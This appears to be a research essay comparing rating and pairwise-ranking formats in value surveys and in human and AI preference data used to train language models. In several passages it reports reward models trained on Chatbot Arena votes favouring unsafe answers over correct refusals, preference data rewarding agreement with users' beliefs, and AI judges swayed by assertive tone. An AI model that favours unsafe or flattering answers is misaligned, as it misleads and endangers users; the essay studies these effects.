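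Moors and colleagues infer that forcing such people to choose does not bias the results. It does seem to have left the sizes of the groups almost unchanged, but this doesn't show whether each person's ranking meant anything. They may have had the same mix of priorities as everyone else, which the ratings had hidden, or they may have chosen arbitrarily. The model split each person across the groups according to how well their answers fitted, so a ranking that fitted all three equally well would have counted towards each group in proportion to that group's size.

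The results are less clear for people who ranked first and rated two months later. Only about 6% of those who had ranked intrinsic aspects highest gave the aspects similar ratings, compared with 13% of the extrinsic group and 14% of the social group. Only around 100 people in this sequence gave similar ratings, so the difference could be due to chance. Asking them to rank a second time would have been more informative, since arbitrary choices should change and real priorities should mostly stay the same.

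### Predicting attitudes and behaviour

Rankin and Grube compared the two formats in 1980. According to *The Measurement of Values for Children*, they found that rankings were slightly more stable over time, but ratings were somewhat better at predicting other things about the person.

Maio and colleagues also found that ratings predicted better than rankings, even among people who had given many values the same rating. But half of the 36 links they tested involved honesty, so the result depends heavily on how well each format measured that one value.

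These findings seem to conflict with the 1980 survey, where rankings did better, possibly because the studies predicted different things. The 1980 analysis used parents' backgrounds to predict whether they favoured self-direction over conformity, which is a relative preference, the kind a ranking measures. Maio and colleagues used single values to predict attitudes, such as whether a person condemns a dishonest act. Someone who rates honesty and 20 other values at the top of the scale may well condemn lying, yet honesty could fall anywhere in the top half of that person's ranking. If this explanation is right, ratings should predict better when the outcome depends on how much a person cares about one value, and rankings when it depends on which of two values the person cares about more.

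### Inglehart's twelve goals

The longest dispute over the two formats concerns the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's theory of postmaterialism. Inglehart argued in *The Silent Revolution* (1977) that politics in rich countries was dividing people who put economic and physical security first from those who put self-expression and participation first. His evidence came from surveys in which Europeans ranked 12 goals for their country. In a factor analysis, the goals fell along a single scale, with materialist goals such as maintaining order at one end and postmaterialist goals such as having more say at work at the other.

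Critics replied that the conflict arose because the ranks have a fixed total. Inglehart argued that this problem was minor with 12 goals because the average forced correlation is only about −0.09, compared with −0.33 for the four-goal version of the question.

The political scientist Jan van Deth compared the formats in a 1981 Dutch survey and recommended ratings unless researchers could handle the fixed total that ranks add up to. Clive Bean and Elim Papadakis had Australians rate the 12 goals and found that the ratings were all positively correlated. Inglehart replied that rating creates or inflates positive correlations because many people go quickly down the list giving everything a high score. He also held, like Rokeach, that values are priorities.

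Hino and Imai also noted that the same people had rated and then ranked the goals in the Dutch and Australian studies, so the first task could have influenced the second. To avoid this, they randomly assigned Japanese voters to one format or the other after a 2007 election. They analysed 522 people who ranked the goals without contradicting themselves and 811 who rated them all on an 11-point scale.

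Before making any correction, Hino and Imai reproduced each side's results. The rankings gave one scale with materialist and postmaterialist goals at opposite ends, while in the ratings, people who rated one of the 12 goals higher tended to rate the others higher too. To correct the ratings, they added a method factor like the one in the American reanalysis. To correct the rankings, they treated each answer as the importance of a goal minus the person's average for all 12, and estimated what the correlation would be without that subtraction.

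After these corrections, the correlation between materialism and postmaterialism was 0.42 in the rankings and 0.79 in the ratings. Hino and Imai concluded that the conflict was an artefact of Inglehart's method. The same kind of correction had turned the American correlation negative, so a method factor doesn't always lead to the same answer.

The result for rankings is less secure than that for ratings. The model has to estimate how much a person cares about all the goals together from assumptions about which goals express which value. It first produced a negative variance for one goal, which is impossible, so Hino and Imai had to set it by hand. When they used Inglehart's original scoring, the correlation fell to 0.26. The correction for ratings also had problems, as four of the 12 goals no longer had a statistically significant link to the value they were meant to represent.

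A positive correlation is also easier to reconcile with Inglehart's theory than Hino and Imai suggest. Inglehart drew on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's idea that people turn to higher needs once they have met their basic ones. As Bean and Papadakis pointed out, this gives people no reason to stop caring about the basic ones. Suppose four voters rate economic growth and free speech, in that order, as 9 and 10, 10 and 9, 5 and 6, and 6 and 5. The correlation between the two goals is 0.88, yet two voters would put growth first and two would put free speech first. Inglehart could use rankings to correctly identify which voters would choose free speech over growth, but not to show that those voters cared less about growth than anyone else did.

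## Whether the format changes judgments of language model answers

The survey findings may not carry over to preference data, because survey respondents judge values in the abstract, while annotators judge particular texts. Bansal and colleagues raised the question for language models in 2023, using 500 pairs of answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Crowdworkers rated each answer individually from 1 to 7. Crowdworkers also compared the two answers in each pair and could call them equal. Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined three of the four judgments into one verdict.

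They then converted the ratings into choices, counting equal ratings as a tie. The verdicts from the two formats differed on 59.4% of pairs. When GPT-3.5-Turbo judged 42,000 pairs in both formats, its verdicts differed on 58%. (The text of the study swaps these two percentages, but its tables give them in this order.)

### What the disagreement consists of

| Outcome for a pair | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
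|---|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie in one format, winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the disagreement involves a tie in one format. Both formats produced a winner for 41.5% of the human pairs, and the winners differed in about a third of those (14.2% of all human pairs), compared with the half expected by chance.

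The number of ties depends partly on how the researchers calculated the verdicts. When they measured agreement between people, they rounded the average of three ratings to a whole number. If they did the same here, averages of 5.3 and 4.7 would both become 5 and count as a tie. They showed GPT-3.5-Turbo each pair of answers in both orders and recorded a tie whenever its choice changed, so some of its ties come from the order of the answers.

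The contradictions were more common among answers of similar quality. When the two formats favored different answers, the answers' human ratings differed by 1.28 points on average, compared with 1.58 points when both formats favored the same answer.

### Separating the format from the people

Bansal and colleagues had 13 crowdworkers rate the answers and a different 13 compare them, so the 59.4% combines any effect of the format with ordinary disagreement between people. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, mistakenly cite the result as coming from the same annotators.

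The study also measured agreement among people using the same format. One person's choice matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting a half match when only the person or the majority called the answers equal. Scored the same way, agreement between formats was 63.1%, from 40.6% full matches and 45% half matches. People using different formats therefore disagreed about as much as people using the same one.

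That makes the 59.4% a poor estimate of how much the format matters, but it doesn't prove the format had no effect. The 62.7% involves one person's choice, whereas both verdicts in the comparison between formats combine three people's judgments and should be more stable.

The test with GPT-3.5-Turbo is cleaner in one respect, because the same model gave both the ratings and the rankings, with randomness set to a minimum. In a smaller check, GPT-4's ratings and rankings disagreed on 50% of pairs.

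A further experiment makes the human result harder to interpret. Annotators saw two answers together and rated each from 1 to 7. On 58% of pairs, these ratings implied a different verdict from the ratings people had given to single answers. Both sets of judgments were ratings, so the difference between rating and ranking can't explain the disagreement. Seeing the other answer may have changed people's judgments, but there was no second round of individual ratings to show whether two such rounds would have differed just as much.

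### The same people in both formats

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, a COMEDI workshop paper, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same people judge replies in both formats. They recruited 33 graduate students in computer science and used 720 conversations from an Anthropic dataset, each with two candidate replies. Two students judged each conversation. Each student rated both replies from 1 to 5 and, at a different time with the items reshuffled, chose the better reply or said that neither was better.

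| Comparison | Same verdict | Opposite winners | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, both rating | 54% | 14% | 0.38 |
| Two people, both choosing | 59% | 19% | 0.40 |
| One person, rating and choosing | 60% | 12% | 0.50 |

Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The version used here counts opposite winners as a worse disagreement than a tie in one case and a winner in the other. Bansal and colleagues used different people for each format, and a similar calculation from their results with human annotators gives only about 0.2.

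Each student's own judgments agreed more across the two formats than different students' judgments did within a single format. This suggests that who judges an answer matters at least as much as the format. Dsouza and Kovatchev nevertheless conclude that the formats may measure different things, partly because agreement was weaker across formats than within them. But it was weaker only after they removed the items on which two students had strongly disagreed, which raised agreement within each format to 0.61 and 0.64, compared with 0.56 across formats. Removing such items is bound to raise agreement between students, and there is no reason for it to raise each student's agreement with themselves as much.

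They also found that students tended to disagree about different items in each format, with a correlation of only 0.2, and inferred that the format determines which items are hard to judge. But with two people per item, where disagreements appear depends heavily on chance, so the correlation could be low even if the same items were hard in both formats.

Nobody in this study did the same task twice, so it lacks the consistency baseline that Moors and colleagues had for work values. The closest substitute comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, in which ten people repeated their choices after three days and favoured the same answer 68% of the time. If the students were about as consistent, changing format would account for only about eight points of their disagreement, at the low end of the 8 to 19 points in the Dutch study. This estimate is rough because it compares different people judging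 different answers.

Wang and colleagues found much closer agreement when annotators gave both judgments in one sitting. The annotators saw two answers together, rated each from 1 to 5, and then chose between them. The difference between the helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the direction and strength of the choice. Annotators who have just rated one answer higher have an obvious reason to choose it, so this figure doesn't show how well independent ratings would match independent choices.

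Ratings can also predict what other people choose. In *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), participants rated answers from models, some of which had instructions to consider what the user implied as well as what they wrote. New participants then compared selected pairs and chose the answer that took account of the implied meaning in 196 of 290 cases (67.6%). The researchers selected these pairs after the rating experiment, so the figure may be higher than for typical pairs.

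### Seeing two answers at once

Moving from individual ratings to pairwise choices shows annotators a second answer and changes the kind of response they give. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) tested these two changes separately in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*. Professional translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or chose the better of two without marking errors. The researchers calculated a score from the number and severity of the errors. The same three translators judged each passage in all three formats.

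When only the presentation changed, from one translation to two, judgments in the two formats agreed on 63.5% of pairs. When only the response changed, from marking errors to choosing, they agreed on 62.8%. When both changed, they agreed on 55.4%. Ordinary inconsistency probably explains much of the disagreement in all three comparisons, but it wasn't measured because nobody repeated a format. The lower agreement when both changed is better evidence of a format effect, although a difference in the number of ties could explain part of it. The translators had also marked the single translations a year before they did the other tasks.

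Translators marked errors more consistently when they saw two translations side by side. When the same error appeared in both translations from Chinese to English, they marked it in both only 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately, but 68% of the time if they saw them together. For English to German, the share rose from 45% to 79%. A translator who sees the two translations at different times can easily penalise a mistake in one and overlook it in the other.

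Agreement between translators improved much less. On a scale like kappa, it was 0.22 and 0.23 for the two language pairs when translators marked errors in single translations, and 0.24 for both when they chose between two. It was highest, at 0.25 and 0.36, when they marked errors in two translations side by side. Seeing both translations therefore improved agreement little when translators only chose between them.

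Ties were more common in the choices (16% to 19%) than in the individual scores (about 7%), the reverse of what Bansal and colleagues found. Error scores can take many values, so two scores rarely match exactly, whereas two ratings on a short scale often do. The number of ties therefore depends on how fine the scale is as well as on whether annotators rate or choose.

All three formats put the translation systems in the same order in nine of the ten pairs tested. In the tenth, the choices reversed the order, but the difference was not statistically significant. As in the 1980 survey of parents, averages matched well even though individual judgments often did not. A developer who only wants to know which of two systems is better may therefore get the same answer from either format. The format may matter more for training a reward model, which learns from the individual judgments.

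Two studies of paintings and image captions, rather than language model answers, found a larger advantage for comparisons. Zhao and colleagues had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings in both formats, with five experts for each type of painting. Agreement between the experts' orderings was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, where 1 is perfect. Each expert rated a painting once on each quality but compared it with about 24 others, which would average out many random errors. The researchers report that comparisons kept their advantage when the number of judgments was equal. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people rated and compared image captions, and their comparisons were also more reliable than their ratings.

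### Reward models trained on each format

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the format affects the finished assistant. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, then used Alpaca-7B to generate 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions. For each instruction, they selected the answer that each reward model scored highest. Evaluators compared the selected answers with answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the researchers calculated how often the selected answers won, counting a tie as half a win.

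| Human evaluation | Gain from the model trained on ratings | Gain from the model trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| By pairwise choice | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| By rating | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

The gains are measured against an answer picked at random, which won 33.9% of the time when people chose between answers. In both kinds of evaluation, the reward model trained on the matching format gained more than the other. Its lead was 5.9 points under pairwise choice, or about 33 of the 553 instructions, but only 0.7 points under ratings, or about four instructions, which could easily be chance.

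The researchers trained these reward models on GPT-3.5-Turbo's feedback because they had too few human judgments. The experiment therefore shows how people evaluate answers selected using a model's ratings or choices, but not how they would evaluate answers selected by reward models trained on people's own judgments.

The pattern was clearer when GPT-3.5-Turbo was also the evaluator. In a test with a smaller reward model, answers selected using ratings won 47.7% of the time when they were evaluated by ratings, compared with 42.0% for those selected using choices. When the answers were evaluated by pairwise choice, the figures were 43.9% and 47.3%. This is less surprising, since each reward model had learned to imitate the judge that later evaluated it. The pattern also held when the researchers converted the ratings to choices and trained both reward models with the same formula, so the difference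 in formulas can't fully explain it.

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on either human ratings or choices between two answers, and found almost no difference in accuracy. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to score the better of two answers higher. The best model trained only on ratings was right 93.0% of the time, and the best trained only on choices was right 92.7%. The latter also used labels for how strongly annotators preferred the chosen answer, and a version that ignored these labels scored 91.5%. The models trained on choices did not score higher even though RewardBench tests pairs. However, the two kinds of training data were unusually alike because the annotators had rated both answers together just before choosing.

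### Language models as judges

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether irrelevant changes in style affect ratings and choices equally. Four open models from 2024 judged answers in both formats. Another model then rewrote the losing answer in each pair to sound more assertive, more complex or more flattering, without changing its content. The judges' preference changed in about 35% of cases when they compared the answers, but in only 9% when they rated them individually. All four models showed a similar gap.

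A judge that gave every answer the same rating would never change its preference, so a low rate of change isn't necessarily a sign of good judgment. The ratings did produce many ties. In another test, both answers followed all the formatting instructions and differed only in style, and the judges were told to assess only the formatting. They gave the two answers equal ratings 85% to 93% of the time, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons.

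Tripathi and colleagues also paired an answer that followed three formatting instructions with one that broke some of them. Making the faulty answer more assertive led the two larger judges to choose it much more often in direct comparisons, especially when it broke only one or two instructions. Their ratings still separated the good answer from the faulty one about as well as before, so the ratings were not just insensitive.

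This is good evidence that those judges should rate answers individually when the criterion is clear and style is irrelevant. It is weaker evidence that they should do so when judging overall quality. In the question about the friend's novel, tone is part of what makes the advice good or bad, so judges could be right to change their preference when the tone changes.

Ties were correct in that experiment, but they are a problem when one answer is better. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), models rated answers from pairs in which GPT-4 had already picked a winner. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B gave the winner a higher rating in only 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in 16.9%. Some of the remaining pairs may reflect disagreement with GPT-4, but every model often gave both answers the same rating.

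Asking language models to choose between two answers doesn't reliably make their judgments accurate or consistent. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) found that the best of its judges picked the right verdict for about 65% of pairs of code translations, and that judges often changed their verdicts when the researchers reversed the order of the answers. The methods that compared answers well were mostly those that also scored them well. *TrustJudge* (2025) documents cases where an answer with a lower score beats a higher-scored one in a direct comparison, and cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

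### What agreement between annotators can establish

Annotators can agree because they share a bias, so higher agreement doesn't always mean a better format, although researchers often treat it as a sign of one. If everyone prefers the longer answer, agreement will be high in whichever format makes length easier to notice. Low agreement does limit what a developer can learn from a single judgment, so the translators' greater consistency with side-by-side translations is still an advantage.

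Dsouza and Kovatchev compared students' preferences with preferences derived from language models by measuring how predictable the two replies were to each model. Agreement was 0.75 or higher between pairs of models and 0.40 between students, but agreement between models and students was below 0.40. Choosing the labels with the highest agreement would therefore have favored the models' labels, which matched human judgments worst.

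Agreement also depends on which pairs the researchers include. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that close pairs cause much of the inconsistency in AI judges and much of their disagreement with people, although these pairs often matter least for ranking models correctly. A study with many close pairs will therefore report low agreement even if its format works well. Wang and colleagues raised agreement on their choices from 0.49 to 0.88 by discarding judgments. They kept only the three most similar votes on each pair and dropped pairs that remained contested or had no clear winner.

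Deciding which format is right requires a standard outside the annotations. Tripathi and colleagues used a program to check whether an answer followed the formatting instructions, but no program can check whether advice about a friend's novel is good. The alternative is to show annotators where their own rating and choice conflict, and ask which they would stand by and why. Bansal and colleagues asked annotators for reasons, but used a separate group for each format, so nobody had to reconcile a rating with a conflicting choice.

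## Which considerations each format brings forward

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) interviewed 11 students who had chosen one bet over another but put a higher price on the bet they rejected. After being shown the conflict, six students changed an answer with a little persuasion. Three did so only after the interviewer explained how someone could exploit the conflict to take their money, and two insisted that both answers reflected their true feelings. One student explained that he had looked at the odds when choosing but at the size of the prize when pricing.

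This student weighed different things in the two tasks rather than answering at random. If annotators do the same, hiring more of them won't make ratings and choices agree, because the results from each format will converge on a different answer.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

In the main experiment, 173 students chose between pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both bets were worth about $3.95 on average. About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each.

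The students chose the safer bet about half the time. Yet 127 of them (73%) put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. Reversals in the other direction were rare, and 83% of the students never made one.

Random choices could produce a similar imbalance if everyone priced the riskier bets higher. But 65% of the students never described a preference as slight, and the reversals persisted when 14 other participants made each decision three times and then played the bets for real money. Six of the 14 reversed every time they had chosen the safer bet, and five did so sometimes.

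Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that someone pricing an attractive bet starts from the prize, which is already in dollars, and adjusts it downwards by too little. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point. Their experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this explanation. The larger the riskier bet's prize was relative to the safer one's, the more students offered a higher price for the riskier bet than for the safer one (a correlation of 0.55), but the ratio had almost no correlation with their choices (−0.03). Students chose the safer bet 73% of the time when the riskier one had the larger possible loss and 34% when it had the smaller, but the losses made no difference to which bet they priced higher.

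Psychologists later called this scale compatibility, meaning that an attribute counts for more when it is in the same units as the response. The students in the 1971 experiment gave prices, although Ghafouri and colleagues cite it as a conflict between choices and numerical ratings. Lichtenstein and Slovic had found in earlier work that ratings of a bet's attractiveness depend mainly on the odds, as choices do. Their experiment shows that a response format can change what people attend to, but it gives little reason to expect a conflict between a choice and a rating from 1 to 7 in preference data.

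### The pull of the most important attribute

In a more closely related experiment, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (*Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, 1988, reprinted 2012) asked people to imagine hiring a production engineer. Candidate X scored 86 for technical knowledge and 76 for human relations, while candidate Y scored 78 and 91. The researchers told participants that both qualities mattered but technical knowledge mattered more. Among people asked only to choose, 65% picked X.

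Other people did a matching task, in which they saw the same scores with one missing and filled in the number that would make the two candidates equally good. Suppose X's technical score is missing and someone writes 90. If X needs 90 to match Y, that person must think X is worse than Y at its actual score of 86. By this reasoning, only 34% preferred X. The gap was even wider in a problem about road safety, where 67% chose the programme that saved more lives at a higher cost, but only 4% favoured it in the matching task.

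People give the most important attribute more weight when choosing between options than when matching them, which is called the prominence effect. Picking the option that is better on that attribute is an easy way to make a choice and justify it. Matching doesn't allow that shortcut, because people have to work out how much of one quality makes up for a shortfall in the other.

Annotators don't do matching tasks, but Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, also tested ratings. People favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when they chose or stated the strength of their preference than when they matched the options or put a money value on them. Ratings fell in between. The prominence effect therefore predicts some difference between ratings and choices, though a smaller one than the 31-point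 gap between choice and matching in the engineer problem. It also predicts that choices with a strength label will resemble plain choices.

### Qualities that are hard to judge alone

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) tested the effect of seeing a second option by changing only how many options people saw and asking everyone for the same kind of response. In the first study, 116 students said how much they would pay for a used music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover.

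| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer from students who saw one dictionary | $24 | $20 |
| Average offer from students who saw both | $19 | $27 |

The dollar figures come from Read the Sequences, a site that hosts essays by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The difference among students who saw only one dictionary could be due to chance (p = 0.1), but the change between the two rows was much too large for that.

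Hsee's explanation is that few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. Students who see only one dictionary therefore have to rely on the cover, while those who see both learn that one has twice as many entries and start to consider that in their judgment. Hsee calls a quality evaluable if people can tell how good a given level of it is without a comparison.

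This explanation implies that telling people what counts as good should remove the reversal. Hsee tested this with two CD players, one with clearer sound and the other with room for more discs. Sound quality was given as a distortion percentage, which meant nothing to most students. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports that students who saw only one player offered an average of $212 for the clearer one and $256 for the one that held more discs, while those who saw both offered $228 and $204. When Hsee also told students the best and worst distortion ratings on the market, they offered more for the clearer player whether they saw one or both.

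The same review describes an experiment with tasks much like an annotator's. People imagined settling a dispute with a neighbour. When they chose between two settlements, one giving them $600 and the neighbour $800 and the other giving each $500, 75% found the unequal one more acceptable. When people rated settlements one at a time, 71% gave the equal split the higher rating. An unequal split looks unfair by itself, but people need to compare the two to see that the equal split gives them $100 less.

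Annotators may show weaker effects than these students because they rate many answers in a row. Hsee and colleagues point out that someone who sees options in sequence can compare each one with those they remember. An annotator's fiftieth rating is therefore less isolated than their first.

### A warm answer with a small error

Suppose a user writes, "I'm dreading my first long flight, from Los Angeles to Sydney. How long does it take?" A warm answer reassures the user, suggests ways to pass the time and gives the flight time as about 12 hours. A dry answer is just "About 15 hours", which is correct.

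Imagine an annotator who would give the warm answer 5 out of 7 for accuracy and 6 for warmth, and the dry answer 7 and 3. If w is the weight on accuracy, the overall scores are:

warm answer = 5w + 6(1 − w)

dry answer = 7w + 3(1 − w)

The warm answer wins whenever w is below 0.6. It wins 5.5 to 5 when w is 0.5 and loses 5.3 to 5.8 when w is 0.7. A format that shifts w between these values reverses the verdict, even if the annotator makes no random errors and never changes their view of either answer's accuracy or warmth.

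Nobody appears to have tested the three mechanisms separately on judgments of model answers, so the entries below are predictions based on the experiments with bets, job candidates and dictionaries.

| Mechanism | Condition | Predicted difference between formats |
|---|---|---|
| Scale compatibility | Ordinary 1 to 7 rating | Little or none |
| Prominence | Annotator thinks accuracy matters most | Dry answer does better under choice |
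| Prominence | Annotator thinks comfort matters most | Warm answer does better under choice |
| Evaluability | Annotator doesn't know the flight time | Dry answer does better under choice, if the annotator checks |
| Evaluability | Annotator knows the flight time | Warm answer may do better under choice |

Scale compatibility would matter if the developer asked for something other than a general rating. For example, an annotator who has to enter the percentage of correct statements in each answer will start with the errors, and may then give warmth too little weight in any overall score based on that percentage.

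The evaluability predictions depend on what the annotator knows. A rater who has never looked up the flight may find 12 hours plausible and miss the mistake. An annotator who sees 12 and 15 side by side can see that they conflict, but the conflict doesn't show which answer is wrong, and an annotator in a hurry may choose the friendlier one.

An annotator who knows the flight time can easily spot an error in it without comparing replies, but may need a comparison to judge warmth. "About 15 hours" seems a perfectly good reply until a kinder one appears next to it. Annotators choosing between replies therefore give more weight to the qualities they find hard to judge in a single reply, and these can be matters of style rather than substance.

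The little evidence from human annotators is contradictory. Bansal and colleagues write in their summary that people rated denser answers higher but preferred accuracy when comparing. In their example, however, the people who compared the answers preferred one for its density and found the other dull, while those who rated them marked the dense answer down for its density and for not following the task. A few written explanations from different people can't establish which pattern is typical. Tripathi and colleagues found that an assertive tone swayed the AI judges they tested more easily when the judges compared answers, which also contradicts any general rule that comparing makes accuracy count for more.

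Hsee's experiment with CD players suggests a better test. A developer could randomly assign annotators to rate or compare the two answers about the flight, and tell half of each group that the flight takes 15 hours. If ratings and choices disagree only among annotators who weren't told, the likely cause is evaluability. If they also disagree among those who were told, prominence is a more likely cause, and rewording the instructions to put comfort first should reverse the gap.

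### What existing preference data rewards

Without such experiments, researchers have to work backwards from the data. In the most detailed attempt, *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) examined seven datasets without deciding in advance which features to look for. For each pair of answers, they converted both into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and subtracted one from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe each difference using about four of 32 possible features. A language model named each feature based on example pairs.

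The researchers estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant. On average, predictions based on the features improved on guessing by about two-thirds as much as an ordinary reward model did.

The five datasets that Movva and colleagues discuss most differ in how judgments were collected. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors ask a question and vote between answers from two unnamed models. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's early collection of comparisons by crowdworkers. PRISM has the slider ratings described earlier. In Community Alignment, annotators picked from four answers that one model had written to reflect diverse values. In the Reddit data, preferences were inferred from users' votes on comments. Movva and colleagues analysed all five datasets as pairs with a winner and a loser.

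| Dataset | Response format | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Pairwise choice | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| | | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Pairwise choice | Gives advice without asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| | | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| | | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
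| PRISM | Slider rating | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| | | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| | | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Choice from four | Practical steps instead of advice about mindset | +17 |
| | | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Votes on comments | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |
| | | Definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |

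Confident responses do better on Reddit and hedged ones do worse in HH-RLHF, while PRISM's participants marked down definitive opinions. PRISM is the only one of the five with slider ratings, but this contrast doesn't establish that ratings reward caution, because it could come entirely from the questions. PRISM encouraged people to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, where they often want a neutral answer.

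The datasets don't divide by format in other respects either. Movva and colleagues found that judges in Chatbot Arena and on Reddit often reward what judges in the other three datasets penalise. Flippant jokes, for example, help an answer in Chatbot Arena and hurt it in HH-RLHF, though both datasets consist of pairwise choices. PRISM's ratings usually agree with HH-RLHF's choices. Differences in the judges and their setting may explain this better than format does. The judges in Chatbot Arena and on Reddit were volunteers using a website for their own purposes, while researchers recruited those in the other three. Movva and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

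#### Safety

The largest effect the researchers found in Chatbot Arena was a penalty for refusing. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one model had correctly refused a toxic request and the other had often written something unsafe. Visitors overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. A reward model trained on the Arena data picked the right answer in only 8.9% of a set of safety tests, where guessing would score 25%. When the researchers swapped the winner and loser in 1,000 of these refusal pairs, the score rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other kinds of test.

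Ratings might not have avoided this, since a visitor who wants a toxic story and gets a refusal would presumably rate the refusal 1. Prominence might make the problem worse in choices than in ratings if visitors care most about getting what they asked for, but that prediction is also untested.

#### Length, agreement and accuracy

Movva and colleagues held length constant, so they can't say how much people reward it. Chen and colleagues found that PRISM's ratings were associated with length, while Bansal and colleagues found no clear difference in length between the chosen and rejected answers in their pairwise comparisons. These two studies can't be used to compare the formats, because Bansal and colleagues capped answers at 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, which left little room for length to matter.

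Sharma and others reported in 2023 that answers matching the user's stated beliefs were more likely to win in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. Ratings of single answers could reward agreement just as much, because users can recognise their own opinions without seeing a second answer. Evaluability would predict a larger effect in ratings when a second answer would have corrected a mistake the user hadn't noticed.

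The largest gap in this evidence is about accuracy. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems, so their audit can't show whether people reward correct answers over confident wrong ones. In 2024, Hosking and others found that an answer's assertiveness affected how many factual errors people saw in it. If the warm answer about the flight were also assertive, its mistake would be even easier to miss.

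A related study, *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025), used a language model to infer the preferences behind 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations. Its "binary ratings" are pairwise choices, so the title could mislead someone looking for evidence about ratings. According to the study, the label "conciseness" shows only that brevity played a part in a choice, not whether the person wanted more or less of it.

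#### Causes other than format

In any format, the answers shown to annotators limit what they can express. If both answers in every pair are polite, the data can't reveal a preference for politeness. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but PRISM's answers came from many models and so differed in style, tone and whether the model engaged at all. Community Alignment's answers were more consistent in style and differed in content, such as whether they raised environmental issues.

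Even a strong preference in the data may not reflect annotators' values. Annotators in Community Alignment strongly disfavoured answers that emphasised sustainability, although 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that people disliked the topic because it was irrelevant to what they had asked. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to penalise sustainability where it is relevant.

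Averages also hide differences between annotators. Community Alignment's annotators disliked paragraphs instead of bullet points more than any other feature, and using paragraphs cut an answer's win rate by 48 points. Yet Community Alignment estimates that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. Recruiting more of these annotators would change the result, even if the rating or ranking format stayed the same.

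The effects of time limits could easily be mistaken for effects of format. Comparing two answers means reading twice as much text as rating one. If both tasks have a 30-second limit, annotators comparing answers have less time to check each claim and may judge by whatever they notice first. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that time pressure encourages snap judgments, but none of these audits varied it. An experiment on format should therefore allow the same time per answer, rather than per task, and record how long people take.

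### Asking the public about values

Some developers have asked people directly how AI models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, an online platform, to agree, disagree or pass on short statements and to add their own. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support across different groups of voters into a written list of principles, called a constitution, and trained a model to follow it.

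Each vote is a two-point rating of one principle, with the option to skip. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever is proposed, could inflate support for every principle, which matters most for those near the cut-off. The format also makes agreement easier because voters never have to choose between principles. For example, two people can both vote for honesty and kindness yet disagree about what to tell a friend who has written a dull novel.

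The statements may also be hard to evaluate alone. Nearly everyone can endorse balanced information, but its drawback becomes clear only when it is compared with an alternative, such as a frank answer to someone about to make a mistake. Judging statements one at a time would tend to favour principles that sound good in isolation. This is a prediction from Hsee's work, and Anthropic didn't test it by having people compare principles.

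In OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment survey, more than 1,000 people from several countries ranked candidate answers to prompts that involved contested values. OpenAI compared their rankings with the order implied by its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It reported broad agreement and changed parts of the Model Spec where people disagreed with the document.

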